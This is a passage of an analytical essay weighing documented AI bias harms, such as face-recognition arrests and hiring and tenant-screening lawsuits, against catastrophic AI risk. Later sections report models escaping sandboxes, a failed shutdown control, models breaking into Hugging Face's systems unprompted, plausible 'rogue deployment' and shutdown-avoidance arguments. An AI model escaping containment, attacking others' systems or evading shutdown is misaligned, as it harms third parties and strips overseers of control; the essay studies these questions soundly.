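The arrest cases are weakest as evidence of social bias, because a false match shows bias only if such errors fall more heavily on some groups. In August 2024, six of the seven people then on the American list were Black, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT*. Yu and Wessler still say that most are Black, but the list now includes several white people, including Kimberlee Williams. The list alone can't establish that the software is biased. Black people could be overrepresented because the software confuses their faces more often, because police run more searches for Black suspects, or because more of their photographs are in police databases.

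Tests under controlled conditions can separate these explanations. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, examined the algorithm that British police use to search for suspects among more than 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. The key measure is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for someone who is *not* in the database that nevertheless return a match. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives these rates:

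| Group | Rate | False results in 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The rate for Black people is more than 130 times the rate for white people, and Black women account for nearly all of the Black figure. This gap is far larger than any of the name effects in hiring audits, and an average across the whole population would have hidden it.

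Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* explains that the gaps arose when the software ran at a lower threshold. The threshold is the score above which a facial recognition system reports a match, so lowering it identifies more culprits but also flags more innocent people. When the same laboratory tested the live system that London's police use to scan crowds, it found no statistically significant differences by race, age or gender at a threshold of 0.6 or above, according to MCTD, a technology policy centre in Cambridge.

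Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police knew of the bias and pressed to keep using the system because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. This makes it harder to dismiss the figures as the product of a bad setting. The data regulator had not heard about the bias, which its deputy commissioner called "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

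The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias and would try it out in early 2026. That is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on the smallest gap the bias test could have detected.

Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month. Nobody knows how many of them concern someone outside the database, so the rates above can't be used to calculate how many innocent people are affected. A false result also doesn't necessarily lead to an arrest. The British figures are strong evidence of bias and the American cases are strong evidence of injury, but they involve different software. There is no proof in any of the listed American cases that the person's race or sex caused the false match.

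The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot likely shoplifters, and the system allegedly misidentified women and Black, Latino and Asian customers disproportionately, according to the AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems*. The Federal Trade Commission said that staff had followed, searched and publicly accused people after false alerts. Under a settlement in December 2023, the company gave up the technology for five years. Because the settlement avoided a trial, the claims against the company remain a regulator's allegations.

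### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that large employers use to handle job applications. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued the company, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

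Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco declined to dismiss the case in 2024, and in May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. In her latest major ruling, on June 22, 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law does not protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. Her reason was that the alleged conduct took place at the company's California headquarters (Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

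Lin also allowed a claim under federal disability law to proceed. The plaintiffs say the software can screen people out through "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. The claims about Black applicants, women and people over 40 are separate from that one.

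Workday calls the allegations false. It says its tools make no hiring decisions and look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". It also says it tests them rigorously for harm to protected groups.

None of these rulings decides whether the software is biased, because at this stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true. Mobley's rejections are a real loss, but he has yet to establish the other three links. The quick rejection at night suggests that software made the decision, although an employer's own rule, such as a required licence, could produce the same email. Each job may also have had hundreds of applicants, so a fair system might have rejected him for most of them.

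Workday's reply is not conclusive either, because job qualifications can be proxies. An employment gap, for example, is part of someone's work history but may also be a sign of illness. The company's test results would be much better evidence than its description of the inputs. If the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs may obtain the kind of access that let Obermeyer's team find the fault in the hospital program.

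Reuters notes that there have been few other lawsuits of this kind, although more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys. Experts say there are so few partly because applicants do not know that software assessed them. The small number of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that the harm is rare.

### The SafeRent settlement

In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat. She had references showing she had paid her rent on time for 16 years, and a housing voucher, under which a public agency pays much of the rent. The building's management company refused her because of a score from SafeRent Solutions, which rates applicants for landlords. She had 324 points and needed 443, the Guardian reported in 2024. She took another flat for $200 a month more.

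Louis and another tenant sued, arguing that the score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent but ignored the vouchers, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. SafeRent denied wrongdoing and settled for about $2.3 million. A federal judge approved the settlement in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent body has validated the method.

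Louis had much better evidence than Mobley that a score decided the outcome, because the building had a fixed cut-off and her score fell below it. She could also put a dollar figure on her loss. The case settled before trial, so whether the score was racially biased in the legal sense is unresolved. The score allegedly left out housing vouchers, which make a tenant's rent much safer for the landlord. Such an omission would make the score wrong about tenants with vouchers, whatever their race.

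### Two systems that their owners stopped

In 2014, Amazon began building a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. It was trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected for those terms but could not rule out that the models would sort applicants by sex in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

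Amazon's recruiting tool is probably the best-known example of biased AI in hiring, but it is a poor example of harm. People familiar with the project told Reuters that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates. Nobody has identified a woman who lost a job because of it. The case does show that a company can find this kind of bias by checking for it.

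After the childcare scandal, Amsterdam took more care in building a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city did not give it applicants' nationality, gender or age, but an early version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers reweighted the training examples, which fixed the problem on their test data. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw jointly reported the case in 2025.

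In 2023 Amsterdam tested the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also brought little or no improvement over the city's caseworkers, so the city dropped it.

Some applicants in the pilot may have faced a needless investigation, but nothing suggests they suffered losses like those in the childcare scandal. The more useful finding is that the correction worked on past data but failed on new applicants, which only a trial on real people revealed. The Amazon and Amsterdam cases became public, but other organisations have presumably built similar tools and either fixed them quietly or never checked them.

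### Pictures of people

In 2015 a user of Google Photos found that the app had labelled pictures of his Black friends as gorillas. It is hard to deny that the label harmed the people in the photographs, who had to see it, even though no one lost a job or any money. The comparison is an old racist insult, and it came from a product that millions of people used. Google apologised and blocked the label.

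Image generators produce subtler stereotypes on a larger scale. In 2023, Bloomberg used Stable Diffusion to generate hundreds of pictures of people in each of 14 occupations. Women made up about 3% of the judges in the pictures, but 34% of American judges. About 70% of the fast-food workers in the pictures had darker skin, while about 70% of American fast-food workers were white. Seshadri and colleagues found that the captions of the training images may explain much of the skew, but a user who asks for a judge will still usually see a man.

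The measured bias in image generators is strong, but the harm it causes is poorly defined. A single picture of a male judge insults nobody, but a girl who sees only male judges might think less of her own chances. Nobody has yet traced such an effect to a particular generator, so the harm could be large or close to nothing.

Google's attempt to avoid this problem failed publicly. In February 2024, users who asked its chatbot Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 got some that showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Other users complained that it would not draw white people when they asked. Within days, Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people, then restored it later that year. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly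 wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

Stable Diffusion and Gemini both applied a default where the context called for something else, the first by showing judges as men and the second by showing Nazi soldiers as racially mixed. A range of faces makes sense for "a judge" but not for a Nazi soldier. Gemini's images also hid the racism of the real German army. There is no evidence that either system's images did more than frustrate people or reduce their trust.

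### The evidence compared

The table runs from the strongest evidence of injury to the weakest.

| Case | Type of system | Was the output biased? | Did someone suffer a loss because of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American wrongful arrests | Face recognition | Likely overall, not shown for any one arrest | Yes, at least 17 people lost their liberty after a false match |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Predictive system | Yes, by official finding | Yes, but the model's share is unknown |
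| Google Photos | Image labelling | Yes | Yes, a serious insult |
| SafeRent | Predictive system | Alleged, settled | The score cost one named tenant a flat |
| Rite Aid | Face recognition | Alleged, settled | Alleged, settled |
| Mobley v. Workday | Predictive system | Alleged, denied | Not yet shown |
| Stable Diffusion | Image generator | Yes, by measurement | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Gemini | Language model with image generator | Yes, by Google's account | Offence, nothing more shown |
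| Amsterdam | Predictive system | Yes, in the city's tests | Needless checks at most |
| Amazon | Predictive system | Yes, according to insiders | None shown |

Only one of the ten cases, Gemini, concerns a language model, and that complaint was about its images. No one in the ten cases lost money, work, housing or liberty because of biased text from a language model.

That may be partly because chatbots came into wide use only in late 2022, and some of the wrongful arrests took more than three years to become public. A language model's part in a decision is also harder to see than a score below a cut-off. If a model's summary leaves out a woman's poor mobility and a council then gives her less care, she will probably never learn that the summary existed.

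## What makes a harm present rather than speculative

A woman who gets less care because of a biased summary is worse off from that day, even if nobody ever links her care to the summary. Some people would call that a present harm, while others would first want evidence that it had happened to someone. Both uses of "present" are reasonable, because the word has at least five meanings in debates about AI.

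### Five meanings of "present"

In the plainest sense, a harm is present if it has already occurred. Kimberlee Williams, for example, spent six months in custody after a false face-recognition match. But a harm that has occurred may be over. Rite Aid stopped using face recognition in its shops in 2020, so any harm the system did to shoppers there has stopped too. The claim that a harm continues needs separate evidence about what organisations are doing now.

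"Present" can also mean that someone has measured the harm, but Christopher Gatlin's wrongful arrest happened years before any public count included it.

"Present" sometimes refers to time. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the one-sentence statement on extinction, argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It asks whether the signatories believe that "existing AI systems or their immediate successors" might kill everyone. In this sense, a harm that has never happened could still count as present if it were close enough.

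Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, think it is inaccurate to call bias a "near-term" risk and failures to control AI a "long-term" one. Bias will be around for the foreseeable future, and failures to control AI could do significant harm within a decade and may already have done some.

Finally, a harm can be present because current AI is already capable of causing it. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in face analysis, argues that software that wrongly labels someone a criminal suspect can endanger that person's life without being superintelligent. She concludes that existing systems with demonstrated harms are "more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real".

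Which meaning matters depends on the purpose. Compensation depends on what has occurred. Any proposal to prevent a harm, however well established, relies on a forecast that the harm will continue. A new law can't prevent an arrest that took place in 2021, only later ones, and past injuries are evidence that more will follow.

### Three meanings of "speculative"

A speculative harm may be unobserved, improbable, or impossible to test for. An article in The Conversation describes AI that surpasses people at every task as an "even more speculative" concept than AI that matches them. "Speculative" could have any of the three meanings here.

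"Speculative" can mean unobserved, improbable or untestable, and a harm can fit one of these meanings without fitting all of them. A flood higher than any on record is unobserved, but it may be fairly likely, and engineers can estimate how likely. A particular airliner is very unlikely to crash tomorrow, although investigators have studied many crashes. If someone predicts that an undetectable flaw will bring down a bridge in 300 years, no inspection can support or undermine the prediction.

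Hoes and Gilardi found a similar ambiguity in their surveys. In their first study, they asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They later asked about capability, likelihood within ten years and impact separately, because the original question may have mixed them up. In the last study, 4,800 Americans rated existential risks lower than immediate risks on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. So the respondents seem to have considered catastrophe relatively improbable rather than unimportant, though their ratings are not evidence of how probable it is.

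Even some people who take catastrophe seriously admit that it is hard to test for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on a safety test may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on the test. The same doubt applies to BBQ, the test of stereotypes. The weakness of current tests doesn't show that better ones are impossible. Cotra argues that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgment, which would be pointless if better evidence were impossible to get.

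### The argument and its steps

In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, 2023), Hanna and Bender describe wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography as "existing dangers" and accuse AI companies of directing regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, call the risks "real and here now, not in a science fiction future". A *Nature* editorial from the same year was titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Price and Connelly criticise the editorial in *Nature and the Machines* (2023) and quote its call for "serious discussion about actual risks".

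People concerned about existential risk have made the same distinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recalls an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to speak about existential risk. Hinton said his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, who had worked with Buolamwini on bias in face analysis, and that hers were not "existentially serious".

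Put into steps, the argument for calling bias present and catastrophe speculative is roughly this:

1. Biased AI systems have injured people.
2. Such systems are in use.
3. So bias is a present harm.
4. AI has not caused a catastrophe.
5. So catastrophe from AI is speculative.

Cases such as the Dutch benefits scandal and the wrongful arrests in the United States support the first step well, though it is uncertain how much of the harm in either case came from bias.

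The second step is less clear, because "such systems" could mean the same systems, systems of the same kind, or anything called AI. Amazon abandoned its recruiting tool long ago. Police face recognition supports the step much better, because forces in the United States and Britain still use it. This strongly suggests that the harm continues, although a more accurate algorithm or a stricter rule about arrests could weaken that inference.

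Step 4 is true, but step 5 follows only if "speculative" means unobserved. It does not follow that catastrophe is improbable, or that nobody can gather evidence about it.

Price and Connelly's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers told the inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman thought the real figure was about 1 in 100 launches. The 24 safe flights before the disaster didn't show which estimate was right, because even at a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. The useful evidence was about the shuttle's parts. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned managers about the seals six months before the disaster.

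Extinction is an even harder case because nobody would be left to observe it. If people call it speculative until it happens, they will still be calling it speculative when it is too late to prevent.

A lack of major incidents is still some evidence that a system is low risk. METR is a research group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) treats weeks of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 without major incidents as evidence of low risk. But this record covers one model over a short period, and it is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor.

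### Observation and forecast in four cases

The difference between present and speculative harms is partly a difference in how much someone has observed and how much remains a forecast.

| Case | Observed | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kimberlee Williams's arrest | A false match and six months in custody | Whether it will happen to others |
| A simulated hiring test | A gap in one model's answers | Whether any applicant loses an interview |
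| An untested care tool in its first week | A council uses it | Whether its summaries are biased, and whether anyone gets less care |
| A model's escape from its training environment | The escape | Whether a later model could cause a catastrophe |

In the hiring test, GLM-5.1 invited applicants with Black names 1.6 percentage points more often than identical applicants with white names. At an employer using this model, 10,000 applicants with white names would get about 160 fewer invitations than the same people would with Black names. Researchers measured the gap, but the 160 lost invitations are a projection that assumes the employer gives the model similar instructions and follows its answers. If recruiters reversed half of the affected decisions, the loss would fall to about 80.

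In a hypothetical case, a council starts using a language model to summarise care notes about older people before anyone has tested it for bias. The closest evidence is Rickman's experiment, in which Gemma understated women's needs and Llama 3 did not. The council's model could resemble either. It may already have harmed someone, and the harm would then be present in the sense that it has occurred. But nobody has observed it, and if catastrophe from AI counts as speculative for that reason, so does this harm.

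That would be a bad reason to leave the tool unchecked. The council can test it now without waiting for a victim. But anyone who accepts this can't dismiss a warning about loss of control just because the disaster has not happened.

OpenAI discusses the escape in the table in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the control meant to shut the model down also failed. OpenAI has since resumed training without live internet access. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had already slowed its training in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated environment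 for running software.

Another incident harmed an outsider. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI reports that its models got past their isolation during tests of hacking ability and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, so the incident is weaker evidence about ordinary use. Still, it means that loss of control has already done some harm, though nothing close to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would probably require a model to stay outside human control, gain resources, resist attempts to stop it and be able to do vast damage, and nobody has observed that whole sequence.

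In May 2026, Bender described such warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Her suspicion is fair when companies that profit from seeming powerful make forecasts. It fits the later incidents less well, because they are specific failures and a pause in training sets a company back against its rivals.

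METR, an outside reviewer, has assessed how close such failures are to a catastrophe. Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as low, up from an earlier rating of "very low", as the blog ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

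The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Anthropic also acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

METR's reasoning partly supports the immediate-risk view, since it implies that a catastrophe would require abilities that the models of July 2026 lacked. But a risk rating that is low for that reason holds only while the models' abilities stay limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concerns the danger that AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's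 early-warning threshold.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is a broader assessment of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. "Plausibly" and "minimal" are large qualifications, but the findings concern existing systems, and other researchers could in principle check them. At least part of the subject can therefore be tested, even though the catastrophe itself has not been observed.

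### Old systems, new models

The best-documented harms from biased AI came from face recognition and risk scores, but people often cite them in arguments about chatbots. Hoes and Gilardi describe the immediate-risk position as "building on the well-documented risks of earlier AI systems". Hanna and Bender move from discrimination in housing and health care to ChatGPT within a few paragraphs.

A critic can object that a wrongful arrest after a false face-recognition match is poor evidence that language models are hurting anyone. Chatbots played no part in the arrests, and they learned from different data than face-recognition software did. Their biases may even be in the opposite direction, as with the hiring models that slightly favour Black names.

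The natural reply is that employers, councils and police forces can now use language models for some of the work they did with older software, and that much of the past damage came from how they used that software. The Dutch repayment rule, for example, would have ruined families no matter how officials chose whom to check. A detective who arrests someone on an unconfirmed match might also act on an unconfirmed summary from a language model.

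This reply is reasonable, but it shows only that careless use may carry over, not that the bias will. It gives reason to expect language models to contribute to some harm, but much less reason to expect the same groups to suffer it. It also depends on how many institutions use language models for decisions about people. Surveys in which more than 80% of American employers report using AI in hiring do not show this, because "AI tools" include older software too.

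### Could present harms build up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, rejects the usual separation between present harms and existential risk. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it. The standard example is a superintelligent system that pursues its own goal by seizing the resources people need. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

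As a made-up example, suppose a society can at first survive a shock of size 100. Each year, damage from AI systems lowers this limit by 5 and repairs raise it by 3. After 20 years the limit is 60, and the society is destroyed by a cyberattack of size 70, which it could once have survived. If repairs kept pace, the damage would not accumulate.

Kasirzadeh's own scenario is set in 2040, after manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights have eroded trust and weakened institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation feeds unrest, and regional conflicts grow into wars because governments can no longer coordinate. If this hypothesis is right, some present harms are early stages of a possible catastrophe. The collapse would still be a forecast even though its early stages had been observed, as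 with the escaped models.

One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered.

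Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and that researchers could monitor critical thresholds and warning signs. But she leaves the values of those thresholds to later work. Until someone sets them, it is hard to know what evidence would count against her hypothesis. In this respect, it is more speculative than the claim that a model can escape its sandbox.

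Bias also plays only a small part in the scenario. Discriminatory profiling appears among the violations of rights, and Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. The cyberattack, blackouts and market crashes could still happen without the profiling. Bias could make matters worse if groups that police often wrongly arrest became too distrustful to cooperate in an emergency. But an organisation can replace a biased model, so bias doesn't build up as reliably as carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore a stronger reason to worry about manipulation and insecure infrastructure than about bias.

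## Whether bias should come before catastrophic risk

People who want governments to deal with biased AI before catastrophic risk usually make two claims. One is that present harms deserve priority, which is a judgment about what matters and what works. The other is that talk of catastrophe takes attention and money away from present harms, which is a claim about cause and effect. Either claim could be true without the other. Work on bias might deserve the next million pounds even if nobody had ever been distracted from it. And if catastrophe were the greater danger, warnings about it could still have reduced funding for work on bias.

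### The case for putting bias first

Spending money on a known fault has fairly predictable results. Police have arrested innocent people after false face-recognition matches, so a rule against arrests based on a match alone will very probably spare someone a wrongful arrest. Nobody can be as confident about the results of research into controlling systems that don't exist yet. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* adds that the unknowns "grow exponentially" as forecasts reach further ahead, making it impractical to plan around them. That argument is somewhat weaker now that models have escaped their test environments, because many of the warnings concern the next few models rather than the distant future.

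AlgorithmWatch, a group that works on the social effects of automated systems, makes a milder version of this argument. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), it accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while models already in use need urgent regulation.

Some victims of bias can also be identified. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in custody, and the authorities who put her there owe her something. That is a strong reason to compensate her, but a weaker reason to put preventing bias ahead of preventing catastrophe, because the next person jailed over a false match is as anonymous today as the victims of a future disaster. A better argument for prioritizing bias is that biased systems often harm people who are already disadvantaged, such as the parents without Dutch nationality, and many people think a government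 should protect them first.

Changing the prediction target removed most of the measured racial bias in the hospital program, while researchers still have no settled test for loss of control. But an easy remedy is a reason to act quickly, and it does not justify a large budget. If changing a target takes a few weeks of work, the developer should do it now, which would leave nearly all the research money for something else.

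### A small chance of a very large loss

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-wrote the article comparing AI with the Challenger disaster, thinks critics of existential-risk research overlook a basic rule of safety. The rule, roughly as Price (2024) states it in *Big bang, low bar*, is that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may disregard it.

Ordinary institutions already follow this rule, deciding who has to prove what by which mistake would be worse. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients so that it misses very few heart attacks. A criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it convicts few innocent ones. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction could lead to eight billion deaths, so Price puts the heavier burden of proof on those who want to set the risk aside.

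Price uses aviation to show how little risk we should accept from a technology that threatens the species. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day, and if three a year have serious accidents, the rate is roughly one in 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even at that level, the expected loss would be 800 lives (8 billion divided by 10 million).

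In a survey of machine learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to an outcome such as human extinction. That is 500,000 times Price's limit. The answers are guesses, but even if they were thousands of times too high, the risk would still be too large to ignore under that rule.

One objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then demand unlimited resources by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a fair point in general, and says that any practical answer has to rely on expert judgment. He denies that the objection applies here, because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

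None of this shows that work on bias should wait. Price himself wants the same community to work on both problems, since regulators will have to deal with both and decisions made now will limit later ones. His rule determines whether a risk deserves attention, but ranking two uses of the same money also requires knowing how much of each harm the money would prevent.

Suppose $1 million spent on police procedures prevents ten wrongful arrests, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 1%. If $1 million of safety research removes a millionth of that risk, it saves 80 lives on average (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.000001) and is clearly the better purchase. If it removes only a billionth, it saves 0.08 lives on average and is probably the worse one. Nobody knows which fraction is closer to the truth, and that uncertainty matters much more than whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

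### Is the argument for catastrophe strong enough?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes after the probability itself. A common argument for expecting catastrophe is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI agents with many different goals will seek power and end up taking it from humanity. Thorstad, also a philosopher, finds three claims in this argument:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
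2. Many agents would therefore pursue power.
3. Many agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument depends on the third claim, but Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly supported the weaker ones. He points out that although money would help with many of his goals, he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

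One defence of the third claim is that training can go wrong. There are real examples, such as an agent that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, while language models understand a good deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

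Another defence is a mathematical result that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. If you reshuffle the values an agent assigns to the possible outcomes, then under most reshufflings it prefers to avoid being shut down, because staying on leaves more outcomes open. Thorstad objects that we learn little from counting reshufflings about the values an agent will really have. Someone who would help an old lady across the street could in principle have had the reverse values and robbed her, but that doesn't mean they are decent only by luck, since upbringing and learning make some values much more likely than others.

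The reply to Turner is good, but the conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence. As with stereotypes, a model can reject something when asked about it and still do it when it has a task to finish. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems although nobody had told them to. That still falls far short of the third claim, which Thorstad is right to say needs its own argument.

He concludes that such strong political concern about existential risk requires an equally strong argument. If the argument is weak, work on present AI harms, poverty or global health becomes relatively more attractive. Price would instead put the burden of proof on those who claim AI is safe, because a failed argument for the danger doesn't rule it out.

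The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Price's rule sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously, while Thorstad objects to the scale of the response. A government could satisfy both by funding research into whether models seek power and requiring stronger evidence before it adopts expensive measures.

Some advocates also count the value of all future generations, which makes extinction look far worse. Thorstad's earlier paper *High risk, low reward* argues that this reasoning fails for people who think the risk is high. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century. It would survive four more centuries on average, and removing only this century's risk would raise that to five. With a risk of 1% per century, the average would rise from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so believing the risk is higher does not make removing it for a century more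 valuable.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the risk stays the same forever. If the risk falls sharply after this century, surviving this century is worth much more. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, also quotes the view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Price's argument does not depend on this dispute, because it relies only on the eight billion people alive today.

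### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The most careful version of the distraction hypothesis comes from a paper that rejects it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, drew on the *Nature* editorial, a blog post by Thorstad and remarks by critics such as Timnit Gebru to build this argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
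   - (a) it increases hype and investment;
   - (b) technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation;
   - (c) AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - (d) political leaders write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of today's AI.
3. So it distracts from dealing with those harms.

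Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment in AI boomed. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the growing worry. Some of the money could also pay for work on present harms.

Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and charities also take part, and they too signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Tobacco and energy companies have also dominated policy in their fields, but usually by playing down risks. Swoboda and colleagues add that warning about extinction strengthens the case for regulating AI now, so it would be an odd choice for a company trying to avoid regulation.

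Their answer to the third effect is less convincing. They mention that Google's chief executive called Gemini's inaccurate pictures "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators. But an apology after a public embarrassment is weak evidence of what a company emphasises when it lobbies, and restrictions on employees are even weaker evidence. They do concede that companies could cause some distraction by talking only about abstract future systems and playing down current harms.

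For the fourth effect, they look at what politicians did. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. This was good evidence when they wrote, but it is now dated. Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Fortune). Federal policy on bias, including its rules on disparate impact, became weaker after that, and concern about extinction had little to do with it.

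Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise. They argue that attention is not fixed and that concern about one danger of AI can spread to others, though they allow for "some" distraction. For example, a developer who worries about bias may want to focus on cleaning the training data, while one who worries about loss of control may think that would achieve nothing.

These objections work best against the sweeping version of the argument, whose first premise lists all four effects together. Refuting any one of them defeats that version, but a critic doesn't need all four. If warnings about extinction led a single minister to cancel a programme on bias, that would be distraction, regardless of what happened to investment. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper is not a neutral assessment.

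### Five headlines and 10,800 people

The distraction hypothesis predicts that people who read about extinction will care less about bias. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

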